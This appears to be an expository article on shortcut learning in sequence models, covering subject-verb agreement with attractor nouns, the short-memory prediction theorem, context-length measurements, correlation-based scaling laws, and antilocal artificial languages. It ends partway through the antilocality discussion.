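# Shortcut learning in sequence models: when short-distance correlations help and when they harm generalisation

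## What a shortcut is in a model of sequences

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on other data, when a different rule would have worked on both. Much of the early discussion concerned images, but shortcut learning also happens in sequence models, which predict elements of an ordered series (words, frames of audio, a robot's actions) from other elements of it. In a series, the obvious candidate for a shortcut is to rely on nearby elements. The previous word or action usually narrows down the next one a good deal, and sometimes it is all the information the task needs. In other cases it is useful only because it correlates with something much further back, and the model's reliance on it goes unnoticed until the data change.

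### How sequence models learn, and how people test them

The most familiar sequence model is the language model, which works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes it as a system that takes preceding text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

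Training needs a number for how bad the predictions were. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss there is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it continues with "that", it is about 2.53. Over a text with T predictions the average is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

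and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, a little at a time, to bring L down. Throughout, the model sees the correct preceding tokens and never its own guesses, a practice with the name teacher forcing. Note that L takes no account of *why* a probability was high. Every position also counts equally, so a model can reach a low average while failing at some rare kind of position nearly every time.

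Most current language models are transformers, whose attention layers carry information from one position to another. For each position, an attention layer computes weights over the positions it can access (in a language model, that position and the earlier ones). The weights sum to one, and the layer uses them to compute a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. The remaining blocks process each position separately, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. The weights can concentrate on a single position or spread over many, so one layer can link a word to its neighbour or to a word a thousand tokens back, depending on what it learns in training. Recurrent networks, an older design, must carry all information forward through an internal state, one token at a time.

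After training a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), developers usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of new data for some domain or task. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) trace shortcuts to several parts of this process, including the pretrained model, the task's data and the fine-tuning procedure.

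An in-distribution test uses examples from the same distribution as the training data, so P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the right answer. Developers get such a test when they split one pool of examples at random into training and test sets. In an out-of-distribution test, the two distributions differ. Du and colleagues report that the accuracy of BERT-base, a small, early language model, was more than 20% lower out of distribution on language understanding tasks.

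### Stars, moons and the missing half of the definition

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution ones. They list older names for the same issue, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to solve problems but was reacting to its handler's involuntary cues.

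Their toy case is a small network, three fully connected layers, that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture a star sits at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. On new pictures with the same arrangement the network does very well. On pictures where position no longer goes with class, it drops to random guessing. It had learned where the object was and ignored its shape. (The position rule isn't even all that crude. Knowing that the object is somewhere in the top half is no help, and neither is knowing that it is on the left; a network has to combine the two.)

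At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three would also fit any further pictures from the same source. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by the same researchers in The Gradient, argues that position and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People expect it to because they sort by shape themselves. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position as a shortcut here.

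This also distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. A shortcut passes an ordinary test on fresh pictures from the same source as the training pictures, while a rule that overfits fails that test despite getting the training pictures right.

But "fails on out-of-distribution data" does not specify which other distribution. Randomising the objects' sizes but not their positions makes pixel counting fail while the position rule still works perfectly, and randomising positions but not sizes does the reverse. So neither rule is a shortcut in itself. The intention behind the task matters just as much, since shape would be the shortcut for a designer who wanted a corner detector. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. To call a rule a shortcut, one must therefore specify both the intended rule and the change in the data under which the two rules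 give different answers.

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that 44% of them judged correlations by whether they generalise to unseen data. The papers rarely specified which unseen data they meant. Bell and Wang object that every rule fails on some distribution, so this demand, taken literally, would make every correlation spurious. They seem right, and researchers can easily fix the problem by stating which change in distribution they have in mind.

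### The keys to the cabinet

For text, the standard example is subject-verb agreement in English. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a network the beginnings of sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet ...", and had it predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural. The intended rule is to find the subject, "keys", which gives "are". A rule that copies the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", wrongly gives "is". Linzen and colleagues call a noun an attractor if it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does here.

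Most sentences don't show whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. In "the kids play", the nearest noun is the subject. In "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients", the nearest noun is "floodwaters" and the subject is "soils", but both are plural, so both rules give "add". Linzen and colleagues found that in most agreement cases in Wikipedia, the nouns before the verb are enough to determine its form without any grammatical analysis. The change in the data that matters here is from ordinary text to a test set full of attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ in number from the subject.

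In the toy task with stars and moons, every training picture was consistent with the position rule. Ordinary text, however, contains some sentences like the one about the keys, and a model that copies the nearest noun incurs a higher loss on each of them. Text therefore contains the evidence needed to learn the intended rule. How much that evidence affects training depends on how rare such sentences are, and on how much easier it is for a network to extract the nearest noun than the subject.

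People also mistakenly make the verb agree with the nearest noun. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes experiments by the psychologists Bock and Miller in which speakers who heard "the key to the cabinets" often continued with "are". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) suggests that if patterns over a few neighbouring tokens produce grammatical text in most cases, they may be part of why language models write grammatically, and it would be odd to treat them only as something that spoils a test. That seems fair for ordinary text, but matching the verb to the nearest noun still gives the wrong answer for "the key to the cabinets".

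### Near, spurious and quick

The nearest-noun rule can cause confusion because it is local, is sometimes wrong, and takes little work. People use "shortcut" loosely for all three properties, though they are separate.

A short-distance correlation is a statistical dependence between a target and nearby elements in the sequence. It is a property of the data and may or may not be worth relying on.

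In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal but comes from chance or a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely. Only 12 of Bell and Wang's 287 papers used a causal definition. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how models come to learn such patterns in training, defines spurious correlations as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the function the model should learn. Bell and Wang illustrate the difference with the tide, which varies with the phase of the moon, as does the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't cause tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do reasonably well, but it would fail if its light sensor were placed under a street lamp.

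The causal question is unusually easy to ask about text because anyone can edit a sentence. In "the keys to the cabinet are", changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" leaves the correct verb as "are", but changing "keys" to "key" makes it "is". Researchers mostly can't intervene like this on a fixed collection of photographs.

A cue's distance does not determine whether it is spurious. In "the kids play", the verb agrees with the noun beside it, so a model that copies that noun's number gets the right answer for the right reason. But a distant cue can mislead. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that hide one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask a question about it. In many of these tests, the question shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can look for matching words instead of working out what bears on the question. Word matching helps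 when the matching sentence is the relevant one and distracts when it isn't, at any distance. A spurious cue also need not be a word that predicts another word. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn to call a tool in response to a cue unrelated to whether they need the tool. A remedy that only discouraged models from using neighbouring tokens would not fix these problems, and it would harm agreement in sentences like "the kids play".

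Then there is computation with few steps. Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a network that reaches in a few layers what a step-by-step procedure would reach in many; formally, its depth grows more slowly than the length T of the input. Take the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The plain method keeps a running bit and flips it at every one, which takes T steps. A transformer can do it in a single layer, where attention sums over all the positions at once and the next block takes the remainder on division by two. The answer is exactly right. It depends on the whole string, near and far alike, and nothing about it is spurious. (The solutions that training actually found were brittle on strings of new lengths. That counts against those learned solutions, and not against having few steps as such.)

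### What distance counts

In text, distance usually means the number of tokens in between. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of how recurrent language models track agreement, counts the tokens between the head of the subject and the verb. By that measure, there are three words between "keys" and its verb and none between "cabinet" and the verb. In a grammatical parse, however, a single link connects "keys" to the verb, so a dependency that is long in words can be as short as possible in structure. Token counts also depend on how the software splits words. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett studied, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two, so the noun before "admires" is one token further back when the model predicts the second piece. "Local context" means the last few tokens, but each study sets its own cutoff, so a claim about local context needs to state the number of tokens.

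The distance between subject and verb may not be the main difficulty by itself. Linzen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the number of the verb. When no noun came between subject and verb, its accuracy held up well even with the subject as many as 15 words back. For singular subjects, the error rate was 0.4% when no noun intervened and 6.5% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a similar result for GPT-2, a transformer: adverbs between subject and verb had little effect, even when they took up as many tokens as a prepositional phrase. The attractor's distance from the verb does seem to matter. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer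 (2023) varied the attractor's position while keeping sentence length fixed. Both people and two neural networks made more mistakes when the attractor was closer to the verb, although people mostly overcame the interference and the networks' performance fell close to chance.

When a model generates a long answer, distance is often better measured in reasoning steps than in tokens. Everything the model writes joins the text it reads next, so an intermediate result can be close at hand even if the facts behind it are thousands of tokens back. In the string of zeros and ones, for example, if the model writes down the running bit after each symbol, every new bit depends only on the previous bit and the current symbol, however long the string, so relying on nearby text is the intended rule. Liu and colleagues found that training with written-out steps of this kind, and with a bias towards recent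 positions, easily led transformers to the step-by-step solution. Conversely, a fact can be next to a question and still take two inferences to connect to it, which is why Modarressi and colleagues vary the length of the text separately from the number of inferences.

In control, where a model picks actions for a robot or a vehicle, distance counts time steps. In the simplest systems, which Liu and colleagues also cover, the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action, so a model that observes the full state doesn't need earlier observations. A camera image rarely shows the full state. For example, a single frame doesn't reveal how fast a car is moving. The number of steps between two events also depends on how often the controller acts. An event one second ago is 10 steps back for a controller that acts 10 times a second, and 50 steps back for one that acts 50 times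 a second. The faster controller's previous action is also closer in time to its next one, so the two will tend to be more alike.

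## How much of the next token nearby context predicts

In "The keys to the cabinet ...", the nearest noun is some help in predicting whether the verb will be singular or plural, and the subject is more help. Information theory can put numbers on this. The entropy of an uncertain outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is also the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), so it measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

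In a made-up example, half of all verbs are plural, and the nearest noun matches the verb in number 90% of the time, for singular and plural verbs alike. Without context, the uncertainty about the verb's number is 0.693 nats. Knowing the nearest noun reduces it to 0.325 nats, so that noun carries 0.368 nats of information about the verb's number. Knowing the subject reduces the uncertainty to zero. The subject therefore adds 0.325 nats for a model that already uses the nearest noun, while the nearest noun adds nothing for a model that already uses the subject. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the information X adds about Y when Z is already known.

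Let h(k) be the conditional entropy of the next token given the k tokens before it. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, h(k) never increases as k grows, because a predictor that uses the true probabilities can always ignore the extra tokens. It approaches a limit, h(∞), the uncertainty that remains given the entire past. The gap h(k) − h(∞) is the extra uncertainty, in nats per token, from using only the last k tokens.

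### How far the uncertainty falls

In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English text to estimate how uncertainty falls as context grows. He took the results to mean that it levels off at about 100 characters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a curve that keeps falling, in proportion to 1/√N for N characters of context. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) puts the uncertainty at about 1.3 bits per character for contexts of roughly 100 characters. A hundred characters is about 20 tokens, so these data cover a very short stretch of the curve.

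Language models can play Shannon's game with much more context. Scheibner and colleagues measured the average loss of four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on web text at each context length. A model's loss is an upper bound on the true conditional entropy because it also includes the model's own error. The loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters (some 2,000 tokens), with no sign of a plateau. Wikipedia articles gave a similar curve. Poetry was harder to predict and seemed to reach a plateau, but it's unclear whether this is due to poetry itself or to how few poems the models had seen in training.

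Earlier studies, summarised in the speech recognition paper *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), found plateaus at much shorter context lengths. A recurrent language model benefited from about 200 previous tokens on average and was insensitive to word order beyond the last 50. Some later attention-based models gained nothing beyond 1,024 tokens, while larger ones trained on internet-scale data improved up to around 10,000, and a model for programming code up to 100,000. English can't have changed enough over that time to explain the differences. Since the loss is only an upper bound, a plateau may just mean that the model has stopped using the context, or that the test documents are too short or too uniform for more context to help.

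Scheibner and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of characters and found that the strong part fades within 5 to 10 characters, while a weak remainder extends over thousands. That remainder alone doesn't show that a model needs the distant character. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a sequence in which every token is the same. Tokens a thousand positions apart are perfectly correlated, yet a model needs only the previous token to predict the next one.

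The falling loss is better evidence that prediction needs distant context, because the loss would stop falling if no token depended directly on anything beyond some fixed distance. But the dependence need not be on one particular distant word. Scheibner and colleagues point out that groups of nearby tokens might all depend on a hidden variable shared by the whole text, such as its topic, and that a model can estimate this variable more precisely as it reads more.

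### The short-memory theorem

A predictor that remembers only a short stretch of text can still do surprisingly well. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that if I is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ tokens has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. In the notation above,

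h(ℓ) − h(∞) ≤ I/ℓ

The comparison is between the "best" short-memory predictor, which knows the true next-token probabilities given the last ℓ tokens, and a predictor that knows the true probabilities given the whole past.

When the statistics don't change with position, the proof takes a few lines. Imagine a newcomer who opens a book in the middle and predicts each token from whatever has appeared since the opening page. The newcomer has no context for the first token, one token of context for the second, two for the third, and so on. A second reader has read everything from the beginning. On the token for which the newcomer has k tokens of context, the newcomer's average loss is higher by h(k) − h(∞). The chain rule for mutual information, which splits what the past tells about the future into one contribution per token, shows that these differences add up to exactly I:

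I = [h(0) − h(∞)] + [h(1) − h(∞)] + [h(2) − h(∞)] + …

No term is negative, so the first ℓ terms add up to at most I. The terms also never increase, so each of those first ℓ terms is at least as large as h(ℓ) − h(∞). Therefore ℓ times h(ℓ) − h(∞) is at most I, and dividing by ℓ gives the theorem. (Sharan and colleagues also cover sequences whose statistics do change, by cutting them into blocks of ℓ tokens and averaging over the blocks.)

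Suppose a newcomer starts a book partway through, while another reader has read it from the beginning. If a token surprises the newcomer but not the other reader, it tells the newcomer something about the earlier pages. The rest of the book contains only I nats of information about those pages, so tokens can't keep surprising the newcomer in this way to the same degree indefinitely.

For example, if I = 50 nats and the window is ℓ = 500 tokens, the excess loss is at most 0.1 nats per token. A loss of 0.1 nats lowers the probability given to the right token by about 10%, on a geometric average. The limit falls to 0.01 nats with a window of 5,000 tokens and rises to 1 nat, a weak guarantee, with a window of 50.

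The distance between related tokens does not appear in the bound. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a finite number of hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. With n states, I is at most log n, so a million states give at most 13.8 nats, and a window of 138 symbols gets within 0.1 nats of the best possible prediction. One such source repeats a fixed string of n binary digits forever. Each digit copies the one n steps back, which looks like a long dependency, but on the order of log n recent digits are enough to work out the position in the string and predict well. The theorem is close to tight for some hidden Markov models, where no predictor with a window much shorter than (log n)/ε can get its average excess loss below ε.

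The information that nearby tokens contain can be hard to extract. The obvious method is to count which tokens followed each possible window in the training data, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ possible windows of five tokens. A better method may need less data, but Sharan and colleagues show that for some hidden Markov models no efficient algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, provided that a certain class of logical problems is as hard as computer scientists believe.

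### If the past carries unlimited information

The theorem applies only if I is finite. This is always true for a source with finitely many hidden states, but it is doubtful for natural language. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) discusses a conjecture, which grew out of Hilberg's work, that the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of n characters grows roughly as nᵝ, for some β between 0 and 1. If so, I would be infinite. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) notes that no computable hidden Markov model with a finite number of states could then be an optimal model of language.

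Dębowski offers a reason to expect such growth. Texts describe a practically endless supply of independent facts and repeat them, because people need reminding and each generation has to pass on what it knows. A longer block therefore mentions more facts that will come up again in the next block. Dębowski also concedes that Hilberg had too little data to support the original conjecture.

Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to estimate the mutual information between adjacent blocks of text in books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia. It grew as a power of the length across thousands of tokens, with exponents of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 when the two blocks had unequal lengths. These estimates use the model's probabilities in place of the true probabilities of English. Chen and colleagues argue that this probably makes the exponents too low, because the model is worst at the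 long dependencies being measured. Measurements over thousands of tokens can't establish what happens as the length goes to infinity, but given these results it would be unwise to assume that English has a modest, fixed I.

Part of the argument holds even when I is infinite, because the proof uses only the first ℓ terms of the sum. These add up to the information that the past carries about the next ℓ tokens, which is finite. If this information grows as ℓᵝ with β below 1, the excess loss still shrinks to zero, at least as fast as ℓ to the power β − 1. This bound can fall slowly. Halving it takes a window twice as long when I is finite, but 32 times as long when β = 0.8.

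### What the average hides

A small excess loss per token can come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from terrible predictions in a few places. Suppose that one token in 100 needs distant context, and that a model without that context loses an extra 5 nats on it. That is the difference between giving the right token a probability of 0.9 and giving it 0.006, so for practical purposes the model fails on every such token. Its average loss rises by only 0.05 nats. Another model with the same failure could make up for this by doing just over 0.05 nats better on each of the other 99 tokens, which takes only about a 5% relative increase in the probability of each right token. Its average loss would then equal that of the model that uses distant context.

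In the earlier example, with I = 50 and ℓ = 500, the bound of 0.1 nats per token allows twice as many failures of this kind, or one token in 50. If those tokens are the answers to questions about the text, a predictor can satisfy the bound and still get the answers wrong.

Sharan and colleagues see their result as partly negative. They think average error is what matters in financial forecasting and in low-level language tasks such as recognising printed characters, so a short memory is good enough for those. But they conclude that average error is a poor way to train and evaluate models when long-range structure matters, because a predictor with no long-range memory can score well on it. They suggest scoring only selected positions or giving more weight to less common tokens, although they suspect that similar theorems might hold for some of these measures too.

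In a 2022 blog post, *Shortcut Learning Hypothesis of Modern Language Models*, the blogger Billy Ian goes further and proposes that language models learn to rely on recent tokens as a direct result of minimising average error. This doesn't follow from the theorem, as the post acknowledges. That a short-memory predictor *can* have a low average loss does not mean that training will produce one. Moreover, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is still the one that uses all the useful context, near or far, and those 0.05 nats are still there for gradient descent to gain. The averaging makes the reward for distant context small, which leaves open whether training gets to it, and when. (The post's list of things that language models cannot do, such as writing long coherent documents, has aged badly.)

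Real text seems to fall somewhere between the two extremes. Scheibner and colleagues looked at how uncertainty varied from token to token, as well as at its average. As context grew, more tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the rest fell slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

### The shortest context that gives the right answer

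Another approach measures how much context a model needs to predict each token. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, define a token's minimal context length as the length of the shortest window of preceding tokens from which a language model predicts it correctly and confidently. A prediction meets this standard if the model ranks the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's.

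They ran three models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, on six datasets. Three datasets had shorter documents (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles) and three had long ones (US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters). They took 100 documents from each dataset and 100 positions from each document, with equal numbers from each range of context lengths. At each position they started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the window until the model predicted the next token correctly with enough confidence. They masked the earlier tokens instead of deleting them, so that the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

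In sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from the long documents, predicting the next token needed at most the last 96 tokens in 75–80% of cases. The number of cases fell steeply, roughly as a power law, as the required length grew. Vakilian and colleagues found the same pattern in seven languages besides English, in medical and mathematical texts, and in code. Whole words and later pieces of words gave very similar results, which suggests that the pattern doesn't come from splitting words into tokens, even though the last piece of a word is usually easy to guess from the first. Adjectives and adverbs needed long context slightly more often than nouns and verbs.

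The result is quite robust, but the 75–80% is a share of only the tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently. Vakilian and colleagues chose this filter so that the models' weaknesses wouldn't distort a measurement of language. It removes tokens that nobody could predict, such as the name of a new character, which seems reasonable. But it also removes tokens that depend on distant context in ways a model of this size can't handle, which is where one would expect long context to matter most. One can't tell from the filtered data how many such tokens there are.

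A model can also predict the right token and still have a high loss on it. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2 with a short window, but gives the right token 0.99 with the full context. The token counts as needing only the short window, even though the rest of the context reduces the loss on it by about 0.9 nats. A large share of tokens can therefore count as short-context under this definition even if long context substantially reduces the loss on them.

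Vakilian and colleagues therefore also define a distribution-aware version, which is the shortest window whose predictions are close enough to the full-context predictions over all possible next tokens. They measure closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. This version doesn't require knowing the actual next token, so it can also cover tokens that the model gets wrong. (They went on to use a related comparison in a decoding method that favours distant context.) For LLaMA-3, the share of cases that a short window could handle dropped by roughly half:

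| Text | Window (tokens) | Right answer, with confidence | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75.19% | 36.36% |
| News articles | 64 | 80.52% | 45.43% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78.15% | 31.65% |

The results depend heavily on the threshold. When Vakilian and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.2, most cases still needed only a small part of the context. At 0.1, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, and sometimes the distribution was U-shaped, with many tokens needing either very little context or nearly all of it. The U-shape came mainly from sequences of 200 tokens or fewer, so even nearly all of the context was at most 200 tokens. The stricter threshold probably overstates the need for context in some cases, since a shift of probability between two equally good synonyms counts as a difference. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026)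 instead measures the shortest context that recovers 90% of the full-context performance on a token.

The window sizes limit what one can conclude about very short distances. For the long documents, the windows started at 32 tokens and grew by 64 at a time, so a token that needed 40 tokens of context would count as needing 96. A token that follows from the previous word and one that depends on a subject 15 words back both get a minimal context length of 32. In "The keys to the cabinet are", both nouns are within that window, so a model could predict "are" from the last 32 tokens whether or not it had learned to find the subject.

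## Why training learns short-distance patterns first

Large language models learn to use nearby context before distant context. Part of the reason is that a limited amount of text gives clear evidence about which tokens go together at short range, but only faint evidence at long range. The network's design and the training objective also seem to matter, though it is less clear how much.

### Noise hides the weakest correlations

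Suppose that "keys" appears four words before "are" slightly more often than it would by chance. A learner needs a large enough corpus to distinguish that excess from coincidence, and the weaker the correlation, the more text it needs.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) argue in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* that the size of the training set effectively limits a model's context window, whatever its architecture allows. Correlations between tokens weaken as the tokens get further apart. The random error in estimating them shrinks as the training set grows, but it is about the same at every distance. A training set of a given size therefore reveals correlations only up to some distance, beyond which the error is larger than the correlations.

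This has been worked out exactly for artificial languages with a tree-shaped grammar. A sentence starts as one hidden symbol. In each round, a randomly chosen rule replaces each symbol with two new ones, so three rounds produce eight tokens. The last token correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbour, which came from the same final replacement, less with the two tokens before that, and least with the first four. In the main example, every symbol had eight possible replacements. Going up one level of the tree adds a random choice among eight on each of two branches, so detecting the next level's correlations takes 8 × 8 = 64 times as much data.

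Transformers trained to predict the last token of such sentences improved in steps, at roughly the training-set sizes at which, according to the theory, each new level rises above the noise. Cagnetta and Wyart also trained transformers on Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia with context windows of various lengths. The loss stopped improving at a training-set size that depended on the window's length, and that they could estimate from the correlations between tokens.

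### From two decay rates to a scaling law

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the model's size or the training compute. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used the argument about noise to predict the exponent for data.

The first ingredient is the strength of correlations. For any two tokens μ and ν in the vocabulary, let

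C_μν(n) = Pr(μ, with ν following n positions later) − Pr(μ) Pr(ν)

This is zero if the two occur independently at that distance. The values for all pairs form a matrix, and its largest singular value, ‖C(n)‖, measures the strongest correlation at distance n. In the texts they studied it falls roughly as a power of distance, ‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β). (This β is a new exponent, unrelated to the one for mutual information between blocks of text.)

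An estimate of C(n) from P training tokens has a random error proportional to 1/√P. The correlation at distance n becomes detectable when n^(−β) exceeds that error, up to a constant, which happens when P is larger than about n^(2β). Solving for n gives the furthest distance that P tokens can reveal:

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second ingredient is h(n), the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power of n, so that h(n) − h(∞) ∝ n^(−γ). Now suppose that a model trained on P tokens makes nearly the best possible use of the last n*(P) tokens and no use of anything earlier. Its loss is then about h(n*(P)), and substituting the formula for n*(P) gives

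loss − h(∞) ∝ n*(P)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

So the exponent of the scaling law is α = γ/(2β). A large γ means that extending the usable context lowers the loss a lot, and a large β means that each extension requires a lot more data.

They measured both rates on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the exponents.

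| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (decay of uncertainty) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Extra data needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Fall in excess loss from 10 times the data | 35% | 28% |

Counting pairs of tokens is enough to find β. There are far too many possible contexts to find γ the same way, so it was estimated by training models and recording their loss at each context length. One of the two inputs to the prediction therefore comes from trained models, which would be a problem if γ depended on the model. However, transformers of several designs, a non-transformer network and a model based on counting all gave consistent curves.

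The predicted exponents matched the measured ones well. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted slopes to the losses of GPT-2-style transformers trained on different amounts of data. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped the predicted range for fits that used up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and all 8 on WikiText. They also ran a more demanding test, using the learning curve for each context length n. According to the theory, these curves are copies of a single curve, stretched by n^(2β) along the data axis and shrunk by n^γ along the loss axis. When they reversed this scaling, the curves coincided. A single slope could match by chance, but the curves coincide only if the model starts using each distance at the predicted amount of data.

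The derivation also assumes that models quickly learn to use the patterns available to them. The results for contexts of up to 12 tokens support this assumption, since the loss approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count short sequences.

These tests reach only a few tens of tokens, the largest usable context in the experiments, while current models train on trillions of tokens with windows of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, correlations also decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and the theory used only the first rate. The threshold concerns correlations between pairs of tokens, which some dependencies don't produce. In a random string of zeros and ones, for example, no single digit correlates with whether the number of ones is odd, although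 all the digits together determine it. Convolutional networks also need less data than the theory implies on some artificial grammars, because they apply the same filters at every position.

### When models learn individual tokens

The scaling law compares models trained on different amounts of data. But a model that sees each piece of text only once has seen more data after each training step, so it should also learn short-distance patterns first within a single run.

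*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* gives evidence for this from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English web text, books, mathematics and code. The study tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of held-out text. A typical token's loss stays high, drops over a short interval, and then settles at a lower level. The study takes the midpoint of the drop as the time the token is learned. On average, tokens that need more context to reach 90% of full-context performance are learned later. This trend extends to tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context, well beyond the distances at which Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory.

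The model also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and code and written-out reasoning later than books and general web text. The study reports average learning times for distance, token frequency and type of text separately, so it doesn't show how much of the delay is due to distance alone. For example, a rare surname that last appeared 300 tokens ago might be learned late because of its rarity, the distance, or both. Chance in training is a less likely explanation, since the losses on the same tokens dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds.

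### Languages without local information

In ordinary text, correlations between neighbouring tokens are stronger and more common than correlations between distant ones. This may fully explain why networks learn short-distance patterns first, in which case a network would learn a distant dependency just as quickly if the data contained equal evidence for it. Testing this requires a language in which only the distance between dependent tokens varies.

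*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) defines a language as k-antilocal if the last k symbols carry zero mutual information about the next symbol. In such a language, the nearby context on its own doesn't help predict what comes next.

A small version needs only the letters a, b and c, arranged in a circle. One generator produces blocks of three letters that move one step round the circle each time: abc, bca or cab. Another produces blocks that repeat a letter: aaa, bbb or ccc. Drawing two random blocks from each might give

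- from the stepping generator: b c a a b c
- from the repeating generator: c c c a a a

Writing one after the other gives a control sentence, b c a a b c c c c a a a. Taking letters from the two in turn gives the antilocal sentence:

b c c c a c a a b a c a

Neighbouring letters in the antilocal sentence come from different generators, so every pair of neighbours is equally likely and the previous letter doesn't help predict the next one. Each letter depends on the one two places back. The third letter, c, is one step after the first, b, and the fourth repeats the second. This language is 1-antilocal. Interleaving k + 1 generators instead of two moves every dependency to a distance of k + 1.

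McInnerney and colleagues used six letters, sentences of about 1,000 symbols and values of k from 1 to 8. The first letter of each block is random and determines the other two, so the lowest possible average loss is one third of ln 6, or about 0.60 nats per symbol. Each antilocal language has a control language made of the same blocks placed end to end. The dependencies in the control are just as strong and common, but they link adjacent letters. Sampling noise should therefore hide them equally in both languages, so the argument from correlations is no reason to expect a difference in learning speed.

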